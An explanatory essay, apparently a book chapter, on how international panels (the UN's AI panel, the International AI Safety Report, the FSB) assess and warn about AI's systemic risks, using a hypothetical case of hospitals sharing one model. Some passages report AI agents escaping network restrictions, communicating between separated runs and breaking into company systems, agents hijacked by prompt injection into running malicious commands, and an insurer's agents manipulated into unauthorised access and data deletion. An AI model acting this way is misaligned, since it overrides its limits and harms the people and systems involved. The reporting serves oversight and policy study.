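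The rule about sources would be the hardest for an AI panel to copy. Journals take many months to publish a paper, so the newest evidence on AI is usually in preprints and companies' own documents. For example, the UN's AI panel cited Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, when it described the software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. Leaving such sources out would make an assessment out of date by the time it was published. A better safeguard is to trace each important claim back to whoever made the measurement. Tracing the glacier claim this way would have taken three steps and led to a man who had made no such measurement.

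### Does consensus understate risk?

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, and critics who accuse them of alarmism make them more cautious. Sea level is the best example. The IPCC's 2007 assessment projected a rise of 18–59 centimetres by the 2090s but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because its authors thought published research gave no basis for estimating it. They stated this openly, yet many readers took 59 centimetres as the worst case. The next assessment included faster ice flow and projected a rise of 26–82 centimetres for the last two decades of the century.

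Consensus does not always make a report too mild. The glacier claim exaggerated the danger, and the IPCC reported in 2013 that almost all climate models had simulated faster surface warming over the previous 15 years than was observed. But the evidence does show that authors may leave out what they cannot agree on, and if the disputed possibilities are mostly bad ones, the report will understate the risk.

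Suppose nine of ten experts put the chance of a week-long failure of the hospitals' AI model next year at 2%, and the tenth, who once ran the company's servers, puts it at 30%. All ten can sign a statement that the chance is "at least 2%", although their average estimate is 4.8%. The tenth expert may be wrong, but a health minister who reads only the agreed statement will not learn that the experts disagreed or that the dissenter had relevant experience.

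When its experts disagree, a panel can publish the range of their views and the reasons for it. The IPCC did something similar in 2021, when it gave a likely range for sea level rise and added that a rise of nearly two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. Publishing a range takes little extra time, whereas persuading every member to agree on the same wording is slow, so a panel can work quickly and still be honest about disagreement.

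### The rules of the UN's AI panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its main rules are short:

- The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity.
- No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.
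- Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so.
- The panel publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need.
- Its work covers only non-military AI.
- The UN Secretariat supports it from existing resources, and any outside donations must be public.

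More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objections of the United States. Two Americans nonetheless serve on the panel, as do two Chinese members. Because the panel allows at most two members of any nationality, the countries that build almost all leading models hold four of its 40 seats. This prevents either country from dominating the panel but somewhat reduces the panel's first-hand knowledge of those models.

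Panel members must disclose their interests, but this requirement does not exclude anyone, and some members come from the private sector. Excluding those members would make the panel look more independent, but they may be the only ones who have seen a frontier model built.

Governments have no say over the panel's text. Its findings need no UN approval, and the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. But governments can influence the panel in other ways. The General Assembly may decide whether the panel continues when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 2027–28 session. The panel also has no budget of its own and depends on donors, so the rule that donations must be public is more important than it seems.

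The limit to non-military AI excludes more than its wording suggests. The panel members treat the malicious use of chemical and biological technology as outside their mandate where it concerns the military. They would probably also have to ignore a contract that gave an army priority over hospitals in a crisis.

### A first report in four months

The panel met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and released its report on 1 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called it preliminary, with the first comprehensive report to follow in 2027. The members had full discretion over the contents. They describe the text as a "broad consensus" and do not expect any member to endorse every point. The resolution does not require them to send drafts to outside reviewers or to publish answers to comments.

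The haste led to errors. The chapter on the economy states that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary gives the earlier date as 1945 and does not mention that the figure is American, so a minister in Kenya could easily take it for a global figure. The disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where they presumably meant "unanimous". These errors do not affect the main findings, but outside reviewers would probably have caught them.

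The most useful passages on systemic risk concern market concentration. The United Nations report identifies several steps in the supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market, including the design of AI chips (Nvidia), the manufacture of the most advanced chips (TSMC), and the machines that print them (ASML). On the concentration index described earlier, an 80% share alone adds 80² = 6,400, more than three times the American threshold. In both cloud computing and the sale of access to large models, the three biggest companies together have over 60% of the market. That implies a score of at least 3 × 20² = 1,200, so either market could be above or below the threshold.

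The members also warn that AI agents create dangers that tests of single agents cannot reveal, such as collusion or conflict between agents. They want evaluators to examine the whole system in use, including the tools and people around the model. In one study they cite, attackers hid instructions in documents that coding agents read, and got widely used agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. If thousands of companies use the same agents, one such attack could work on all of them.

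Governments mostly depend on the test results that developers choose to share for evidence about safety. So does the panel, which has no right to demand evidence either. The panel also notes that developers have no common standard for analysing how people use their models without violating privacy, and that they cannot see who uses a model that anyone can download. Both problems make it harder for a monitor to count the hospitals that depend on AI.

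The report lists seven areas where the members cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether gains on single tasks will raise the productivity of whole economies;
- the effect on jobs;
- how far AI helps private groups to make biological or chemical weapons;
- environmental costs;
- the full effects of the global supply chain;
- whether governance measures work in practice;
- how effects on individuals add up to effects on societies.

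The list does not include the shared dependence of essential services on a few models, although the evidence on it is at least as thin. The members offer the list only as examples, so they may still take up this subject.

They handle uncertainty unevenly. On jobs, they report two conflicting results: a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, and effects close to zero in Denmark. On productivity, they show how far the forecasts diverge and which assumptions cause the divergence. But unlike the IPCC, they do not grade their findings by confidence. They write that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which could mean a chance of 1% or of 50%.

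### The thematic briefs and their critics

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, in September 2026. It describes the Hugging Face incident, in which, between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. The panel had no access of its own, so it relied on disclosures by the two companies, wider research, and the published investigation by METR, which had better access. Using published findings from an assessor with such access is probably the best way for a scientific panel to learn about events inside companies.

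The brief contains no recommendations and no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is. Its most relevant point for a systemic monitor is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses stronger language, including the line "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Many more people will read that line than the brief, so the panel should edit its press releases as carefully as its findings.

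Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the whole approach in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The three argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, since it gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly. They see the incident as a failure of corporate oversight, for which liability law already provides a remedy. They also complain that the brief attributes motives to software, as in its passage about agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the good of the group.

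The complaint about language is fair, because the members say such words are only shorthand and then use them as more than that. The larger objection is weaker, because the two explanations are compatible. The panel gives neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and the brief discusses liability, including the difficulty of proving what caused a loss. A court can make OpenAI pay for the damage without anyone learning whether the next generation of agents will behave the same way. But the critics have identified a real danger for a monitor, which is that people who come to regard such failures as mysteries of machine behaviour may not ask which companies neglected their security, and how.

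Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a related criticism of the July report. He finds that official definitions of AI since 2019 have mentioned the people who design and train the systems less and less. The panel's definition continues the trend, although the report elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. The definition matters because governments may copy it into laws, and a reporting duty works only if the law makes clear who has to report.

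The second brief, on how countries can build their own AI capacity, appeared in November, just before the Barbados summit. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, reports large gaps in AI performance in many less-used languages, and that users can sometimes bypass AI's safety protections more easily in those languages. The panel sees several routes to AI capacity besides building frontier models, such as adapting models that anyone can download. Countries that do this can "sidestep many AI risks", according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

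Making a model available to download can reduce some systemic risks and increase others. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines will not lose it when the developer's servers fail, and the developer cannot withdraw it. But if fifty countries adapt the same model, they may all inherit the same flaw, and nobody will have a list of who needs to be told. A later brief could usefully examine this trade-off. The panel has said it may write about financial markets, where supervisors already have some data on who uses which AI systems.

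The panel only summarises existing research, so the UN overstates its role by calling it an "early-warning system". Its first brief appeared about two months after the events it describes, which is fast for a scientific body but late for a hospital that needs a warning.

### The International AI Safety Report

The other large assessment grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by the first full edition in January 2025 and the second, which is the most recent, in February 2026. The team also published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025.

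A team of more than 30 writers, with Yoshua Bengio as chair, produced the International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Over 100 experts contributed. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on the draft, as did companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers had full discretion over the text and made no policy recommendations. The 29 countries named as having nominated advisers include China but not the United States.

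The *International AI Safety Report* has government advisers without a veto, which is a good compromise. They can point out what their ministers will find unclear or implausible, and the writers can ignore them. According to a British government notice about the report, the advisers are also expected to promote the findings at home, which gives each country somebody who knows the text well. The report's weakness is its dependence on Britain, whose AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat. The British state also owns the copyright. A British government that lost interest could presumably end the series, whereas ending the UN panel would take a decision by the General Assembly.

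The second edition of the International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN panel. Unfortunately, this removed the first edition's section on market concentration and single points of failure, which covered almost exactly the hospitals' problem. The second edition's part on "systemic risks" covers only labour markets and human autonomy. These are large social effects, but they are not failures that spread from one organisation to another. Leaving the section out makes sense for a report on frontier models, since an old, cheap model can also be a single point of failure. But it left the subject to a UN panel that has so far described who dominates the supply chain and not who depends on it.

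### Speed, control and dissent

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A full set of reports every five to eight years | A yearly report; briefs within months | About one edition a year, with occasional short updates |
| Independence | Unpaid scientists, under a policy on conflicts of interest | Members serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests | Writers have full discretion; Britain provides part of the secretariat |
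| Government control | Strong: governments elect the bureau, nominate authors and approve the summary line by line | Moderate: governments appoint the members but do not approve the text | Weak: governments nominate advisers, who only comment |
| Access to company data | No special access | No right to data; relies on published disclosures | No right to data; companies comment on drafts |
| Handling of dissent | Published answers to all comments; fixed terms for confidence; governments can have differing views recorded | Broad consensus; members need not endorse every point | The chair has final responsibility; the text need not reflect every contributor's view |

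The differences in speed matter more for AI than for the climate. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If task length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during the t months a document takes to produce.

| Document | Months to produce | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
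| IPCC report on physical science (2021) | 40 | About 50 to 1,000 times |
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | 12 | 3.3 to 8 times |
| UN panel's preliminary report | 4 | 1.5 to 2 times |
| UN panel's first brief | 2 | 1.2 to 1.4 times |

The months are counted from the choice of authors for the IPCC, the start of planning for the Safety Report, the first meeting for the UN's preliminary report, and the end of the incident for the brief. The comparison is somewhat unfair to slow procedures, because authors can keep adding new evidence. The IPCC, for example, accepted papers until about six months before publication. Even so, a 40-month procedure would be too slow for an assessment of what the best AI models can do.

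Other findings go out of date more slowly. How long a hospital needs to change suppliers probably depends on contracts and staff training, and may be much the same next year, so there would be time for several rounds of comments on an assessment of that question. The panels could therefore sort their findings by how fast they go out of date, and reserve the slow procedure for findings that stay current longer.

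### Can one assessment meet every need?

Before the UN panel existed, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues (2024), at the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single process could do everything governments want. Wide membership and a broad scope make an assessment more legitimate, but also slower and vaguer in its conclusions. A small group of specialists can work faster and in more depth, but many governments will not regard its findings as their own. Pouget and colleagues proposed separate but connected efforts, with the UN leading a broad one and independent experts continuing the narrower work that had begun at Bletchley.

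This is roughly what has happened, and the argument behind it seems right. The IPCC's procedure wins the agreement of 195 governments largely because it is slow, and nobody has found a faster way to get that agreement. With two assessments, governments can quote whichever one suits them, but they can already pick convenient sentences from a single report, and a conflict between two careful assessments would at least show where the evidence is weak.

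A greater worry is that the UN panel and the Safety Report are less independent than they look. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are members of the panel and were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN's preliminary report also cites the Safety Report for several of its central claims, including that safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill. Sharing people makes coordination easier, but it means that agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it appears. The real correlation between their errors is unknown, but if it were 0.5, the formula for models with correlated errors would give the two assessments the weight of 2 / 1.5, or about 1.3, independent ones.

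Neither assessment was designed to answer a systemic monitor's narrow questions, such as whether a backup model from a different company really protects a hospital. The monitor could commission its own short assessments. It might allow two weeks to choose a dozen authors, eight to write a draft, four for anyone to comment, and four to revise the text and publicly answer the comments. The total of 18 weeks is about as long as the UN panel took to produce its first report. The authors would use the IPCC's terms for confidence, with the numbers beside them, and anyone who disagreed could add a signed page. Governments would see the draft when everyone else did and would not vote on it.

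## Turning findings into warnings and action

A monitor can seldom fix the problems it finds, so it has to persuade a ministry, a regulator or a company to fix them, usually before anything has gone wrong. The imaginary review of a country with 60 hospitals found that six of the ten hospitals in its sample rank emergency patients with the same model, bought through four vendors. If the reviewers publish that finding and do nothing more, the hospitals may well still depend on the same model a year later.

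### From a finding to a repair

The monitor would first compare the finding with its other sources. The model's provider may have stated in its yearly report how many hospitals it serves. Incident reports may show how long the last outage lasted, and scientists may have tested whether a backup model makes the same mistakes. These sources strengthen the finding only if they are independent. If the reviewers copied a figure from the provider's report, the monitor still has only one source for that figure.

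The monitor then has to judge how far a failure would reach. With a sample of only ten hospitals, the 95% confidence interval for the number that share the model is wide, from 18 to 51 of the 60, but it may be enough to act on. If the region can cope with losing the software for at most 20% of its patients, as in the earlier example, and the hospitals are of similar size, even 18 hospitals (30%) are too many. The monitor can then ask for action now and a full count later.

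Likelihood is harder to judge because nobody has a long record of shared AI models failing, whereas insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of houses. Jackson and colleagues describe a method adapted from nuclear safety, in which assessors trace how a harm would come about, place the risk in a band instead of giving it a single probability, and write down their assumptions. An official could defend a band such as "once in one to five years" more easily than a figure such as "23% a year", even though the band is less impressive.

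The monitor would enter the result in a *risk register*, a shared list of known risks in which each has an owner and a date. The entry for the hospitals might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | One model ranks emergency patients at 18 to 51 of 60 hospitals |
| Evidence | Contracts of ten hospitals; answers from four vendors |
| Likelihood of a failure lasting over an hour | Once in one to five years; low confidence |
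| Reach | At least 30% of emergency patients; the region can cope with 20% |
| Already warned | Health ministry, the four vendors, the model's provider |
| Action and owner | The hospital regulator runs a drill without the software at every hospital |
| Date of check | Six months from now, by unannounced visits to five hospitals |
| Reason to change the entry | Drills show that staff sort patients by hand without delay |

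Each entry must name a specific owner. If it said "governments should improve resilience", no official would have to explain six months later why nothing had happened. Where several countries depend on the same model, each country needs its own owner, because a health ministry cannot order drills abroad.

The check may also show that the monitor measured the wrong thing. Suppose the drills go well at 50 hospitals and badly at ten small ones where only one nurse works at night. Night staffing would then be a better indicator than the model's share of patients, and the monitor should change its yearly questions to ask about it.

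### Why breach reports rose in Japan

Monitors often have to start from a sudden change in a figure. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose at least sevenfold, from fewer than seven reports to about 52. Nippon.com tentatively links many of the breaches to AI.

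Chance cannot explain a change this large. At the spring rate, the regulator would have expected at most about 107 reports in 16 days. More attacks are the obvious explanation, and probably part of the true one, but several other things would also raise the count:

- An intruder breaks into one company that stores data for 300 clients, and all 300 file a report.
- Firms read about attacks elsewhere, search their old logs and discover breaches from the summer.
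- Firms that used to keep quiet start to report, because a breach no longer looks like a sign of unusual carelessness.
- The regulator changes its form, or counts a first notice and the later full report separately.

These effects multiply. If firms had become twice as likely to notice a breach and one and a half times as likely to report it, reports would have tripled even with no change in the number of attacks. A 7.8-fold rise in reports would then mean that attacks had risen about 2.6 times (7.8 / 3), which is still alarming but only a third of the raw increase.

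The right response depends on why reports have risen. If most of them come from one supplier, the monitor should warn that supplier's other clients, perhaps in other countries. If hundreds of separate intruders are using the same cheap tools, it should warn every firm. If firms are mostly finding old breaches, the worst may already be over. The regulator could largely settle which explanation is right by publishing three more numbers: how many separate intrusions the 830 reports describe, how many began before October, and how many involve a supplier that appears in another report. Meanwhile, the monitor could tell other countries' regulators about the rise the same day, as long as it said the cause was unknown.

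### One week of outages in November

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes…* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that there had been a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

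Five prominent failures in a week could be a coincidence. How likely that is depends on how many organisations would have made the news if they had failed. If 200 such organisations each have a serious outage every two years on average, there are 100 outages a year, or just under two a week. If the outages are independent, five or more will fall in the same week about 5% of the time, which is two or three weeks a year. With only 50 outages a year, such a week comes about once every six years. Nobody keeps a worldwide list of serious outages, so we don't know which figure is closer.

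The organisations could also share a cause that none of them can see in its own records. According to Associated Press, many are racing to install fixes for security flaws that AI has found, and hurried fixes can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed such a fix for the NSA's outage. If the same thing had happened at the bank and at Apple, each would have found a different faulty update in its logs and truthfully reported an unrelated technical problem. Installing fixes more slowly is also risky. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) mentions a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about the dangers of falling behind as the pace of fixes increases.

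A monitor could test this explanation by asking all five organisations whether they had installed an urgent fix in the two days before the failure. How strongly four yes answers would support it depends on how often large organisations install such fixes anyway. If half of all two-day periods contain one, four or more of the five would answer yes by chance 19% of the time, compared with about 1 time in 2,200 if only a tenth do. The monitor therefore has to ask the same question about ordinary weeks, when nothing failed. Few organisations would think to keep that record unless somebody had requested it in advance.

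### How often an alarm is right

Even a good alarm is usually wrong when the danger is rare. Suppose that real danger is present in 2% of quarters, and that the monitor's alarm catches 80% of these but also sounds in 10% of safe quarters. Out of 1,000 quarters, 20 are dangerous and the alarm catches 16. It also sounds in 98 of the 980 safe ones. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

16 / (16 + 98) ≈ 14%

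Over 25 years, ministers would hear about 11 alarms, only one or two of them correct. Many ministers would have stopped listening by the fifth false alarm.

The alarm is still useful. It raises the estimated chance of danger from 2% to 14%, and fewer than 0.5% of quarters without an alarm are dangerous. Whether an alarm justifies a response depends on the cost of that response. Suppose a failure would cost the hospitals 100 million euros, and either a drill or a second supplier would prevent half of that loss. At a 14% chance of danger, the expected saving is 7 million euros, which justifies a drill that costs 1 million but not a second supplier that costs 20 million.

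A second alarm can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. With the same accuracy, it would confirm an average of 12.8 of the 16 correct alarms and 9.8 of the 98 false ones. When both alarms sound, the chance of danger is 57% and the expected saving is 28 million euros, so the second supplier becomes worth paying for.

| Share of quarters with real danger | One alarm is right | Two independent alarms are right |
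|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% |
| 2% | 14% | 57% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% |
| 10% | 47% | 88% |

A monitor that waits for both alarms would miss more than a third of dangerous quarters, though, because two such alarms sound together in only 64% of them. If both alarms use the same incident database, they will tend to be wrong together, and the second will add little. The shares in the first column are guesses, because nobody has watched AI for enough quarters to know whether the true share is 1% or 10%.

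An international monitor has reason to issue warnings in steps. After one alarm, it could privately ask a ministry to check its backups, and keep public warnings and expensive requests for cases that a separate source confirms. The World Health Organization long had only one formal level of alarm for outbreaks. In 2024, governments added a higher one, the "pandemic emergency".

### Whom to warn, and whether to do so publicly

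The European Systemic Risk Board can send a warning or recommendation to the EU, member states or their supervisors. It cannot compel them to act, but recipients of a recommendation must report what they have done or justify doing nothing. Publishing either one requires a two-thirds majority, and the board must tell the EU's Council of ministers beforehand.

In November 2016 the board published warnings to eight countries about their housing markets. In 2019 it issued formal recommendations to six of them because they had not done enough. Three years is a long time for a vulnerability to persist, but the board at least had a record of which countries it had warned and about what.

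Secrecy is sensible when a warning could cause the damage it describes. Bank supervisors worry about runs, and AI has a rough equivalent. Suppose one provider serves 60% of a country's hospitals, and a second serves 20% and has capacity for 25%. If a public warning about the first led a third of its customers to switch in the same week, the second would have to serve 40% of the hospitals, and both providers would be in trouble. A private warning would give the hospitals time to switch in turn.

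A private warning is easy to ignore. Security researchers deal with this by telling the maker of faulty software in private and setting a date, often 90 days later, on which they will publish the flaw whether or not it has been fixed. A monitor could do the same with most dependencies. It would need exceptions, because a date that gives a software company time for a fix may be too soon for a hospital in the middle of a three-year contract, and publishing details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers.

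### The early warning exercise

The Early Warning Exercise is the oldest regular channel of this kind for global financial risks. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the FSB have run it since 2009 at the request of the G20's leaders. Twice a year, their staff prepare scenarios that are unlikely but would do great damage. The IMF concentrates on the economy and its links with finance, and the FSB on regulation and the financial system. They present the results to finance ministers and central bank governors at the IMF's spring and annual meetings.

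The staff look for combinations of a vulnerability and a trigger that would call for changes to current government policies, rather than trying to predict the next crisis. The exercise gives the warning directly to people who can act on it, which most scientific panels cannot do.

The ministers meet in private, and the IMF doesn't publish the results. This allows staff to name a country or a bank without starting a panic. But after more than 30 exercises, outsiders cannot tell how many warnings were right, what ministers did about them, or whether anyone has presented a scenario in which a shared AI model fails. For AI, the organisers could publish each warning after five years, which would protect the markets and still let outsiders assess the warnings and the response to them.

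### Qualified alerts in the EU

The EU AI Act gives its scientific panel (which is separate from the UN's) a formal way to set off an investigation. Under Article 90, the panel can send a *qualified alert* to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model either poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, in the narrower legal sense. The alert must give reasons, the relevant facts and a contact at the provider.

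After informing a board of the member states, the Commission may demand documents, evaluate the model and require changes. It can also decide to do nothing. Even so, the procedure has much of what the hospitals' case needs: a named sender, a named recipient, a minimum requirement for evidence, and legal powers to act.

It is unclear whether the panel could send an alert in the hospitals' case. The first ground refers to any general-purpose model, which would include an old, cheap one. But the article's heading refers to "systemic risks", and the panel has to name the provider of a "model with systemic risk", which suggests that lawmakers had only the most advanced models in mind. A cautious panel would probably ask the AI Office for its view before sending an alert about an old model.

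The panel also started late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission was planning to rely on qualified alerts for a year, because companies' duties would begin that August and its own full powers only in August 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the 60 experts on 1 June 2026, so the panel had no members to send alerts for ten of those twelve months. It held its first meeting in the summer and its second on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. There is no public sign that it has sent an alert, which is unsurprising for a panel six months old, so nobody knows how quickly the Commission would react to one.

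### The Financial Stability Board in 2026

The FSB has gone further than any other international body in moving from findings about AI to action. It assessed the risks in 2024, proposed indicators in 2025, and published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in June 2026. Practices 1 to 4 cover how a financial firm's board and managers oversee AI in general. Practices 5 to 10 cover each use of AI, from the first risk assessment through the choice of model, data, explanation of results, testing and human oversight. Practice 11 covers cyber risk, and practice 12 covers outside suppliers.

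The FSB calls the draft practices a "menu" and says it does not intend to set an international standard. Large firms, and those that use AI in critical functions, should do more than small ones. FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* notes that the FSB did not design the practices to tackle the risks of frontier models directly, although some would help. Comments closed on 22 July.

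On 31 August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, gave a separate warning about frontier models in a two-page letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He named the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk as the most immediate concern for the financial system and wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). He reasoned that AI may change how fast, widely and cheaply attackers can work, and that many financial firms rely on the same few technology suppliers, so one successful attack could undermine confidence in the whole system.

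Bailey asked governments to support the safe release and deployment of models, and firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption at many firms at once. He pointed out that many countries have no procedures for managing the release of advanced models. The FSB itself was still "looking at what steps it can take".

This was a clear public warning to people with real power, but it set no dates and assigned responsibility only to "jurisdictions". In *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*, the blogger elmerdata points out that Bailey announced no rule, stress test or data collection, and that the passage on frontier AI is only three paragraphs long. The blogger finds more substance in the request to prepare for simultaneous disruption, because no firm can do that alone.

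The final text of the 12 practices came out on 15 October. The FSB added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), but the practices are still voluntary. One case study comes from a large life insurer, which found in tests that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. Other insurers can learn more from these specific failures than from a general warning about autonomy.

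The practices are advice to individual firms, and every firm could follow all 12 without reducing the shared risk very much. Under practice 12, a bank should consider concentration in its supply chain. A careful bank may respond by choosing the largest and most reliable provider, and if every bank does the same, concentration increases. Supervisors would have to combine the banks' answers to notice this, which is the purpose of the FSB's 2025 indicators. The practices and the indicators would be more useful if supervisors everywhere asked for the figures behind practice 12 in the same format.

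AI will stay on the FSB's agenda in 2027, according to the summary of its October letter reproduced in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026). At a meeting in Basel on 16 and 17 November, FSB members also discussed the rapid growth of debt that pays for AI investment. 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026) reports their concern that borrowers could struggle to repay if AI companies' valuations or revenue fall short. Financial regulators are more familiar with debt problems than with shared models, so there is some danger that debt will take time away from their work on shared models.

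### The UN route from Geneva to New York

The United Nations has a forum that includes nearly every government, but it leads only to discussion. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to the CADE Project's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. It was meant to let governments and others discuss cooperation and share what they had learned.

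The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. The most common themes were gaps in access to AI, poorer countries' need for computing power, data and skills, the protection of human rights and children, and cooperation in general. The co-chairs also noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". A co-chairs' summary records what participants said and does not oblige any government to act.

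The Center on International Cooperation (2026) describes the next steps in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*. In October the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea to lead the second Dialogue, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must also hold talks among governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

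The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has to present its findings at every Dialogue, so governments do hear its evidence. In September the panel warned that a local failure of AI agents could spread across organisations and borders. If it made a similar finding about hospitals in December 2026, governments would formally hear it in May 2027 and might list the subject as a priority that September, nine months after the finding. At that point nobody would yet have instructions to count hospitals, and nobody at the UN would be responsible for checking in 2028 whether anyone had counted them.

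Governments could achieve more within the present mandate by agreeing, in the common understandings, to each name a contact for urgent warnings about AI and to answer such warnings within a few days. This would cost very little and would not require them to settle their argument about institutions, though countries that oppose any global oversight of AI might still object.

### The IMF before 2008

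A monitoring body can have an excellent way to reach governments and still give them the wrong message. In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (2011) examined how the IMF monitored the world economy from 2004 to 2007. The IMF gave few clear warnings of the crisis, even though it had a mandate, regular access to governments and a large staff of economists.

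Some IMF staff did see the dangers. The IMF's reports on financial stability discussed many of the weaknesses that later mattered, but in general terms and without estimating the possible damage. The optimistic overall outlook further weakened their effect. In August 2005 the IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned central bankers at a conference in Wyoming that financial innovation might have made the world riskier. The evaluators found that his warning did not change the IMF's own work programme.

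Iceland's banks collapsed in October 2008, after their assets had grown from about 100% of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost 1,000% in 2007. IMF staff had noted the banks' size but had not treated it as an urgent problem. In 2007 they began their appraisal by calling the country's medium-term prospects "enviable".

The evaluators blamed several things. Economists at the IMF mostly thought alike and believed a major crisis in a rich country was unlikely. The departments that studied economies worked too separately from those that studied financial markets. Some staff held back criticism of large countries because they expected managers to side with those countries' governments. After the Asian crisis of the 1990s, the IMF had begun regularly checking for vulnerable countries, but it left out the rich ones. The United States did not agree to a full assessment of its financial system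 until after the crisis had begun.

The signs of the financial crisis look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, and most governments shared the IMF's optimism. A blunt warning in 2006 might have changed nothing, because American and British officials were proud of their financial systems and the IMF had even recommended their approach to other countries. There is stronger evidence about how the warnings became weaker inside the IMF than about what effect stronger ones would have had.

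Several of these failures could easily happen again with AI. A monitor would most fear angering the countries with the largest AI companies, and its experts would often come from those companies or hope to work for them. A few rules would help. The headline of a report should give the worst credible finding as well as the most likely outcome. A warning should include a number, such as the share of patients at risk, because editors can soften an adjective more easily than a figure. Staff who disagree should be able to write to the governing board directly, and the monitor should publish a yearly list of warnings it considered and dropped. The list would sometimes embarrass the monitor, but without it nobody would learn about another warning like Rajan's until an evaluation years after the crisis.

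### Who could coordinate an emergency response

Once a shared model fails, it is too late for warnings and somebody has to organise the response. A case similar to the faulty update in the hospital example occurred on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at hospitals, banks and airlines. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, one at a time, which took days at some organisations.

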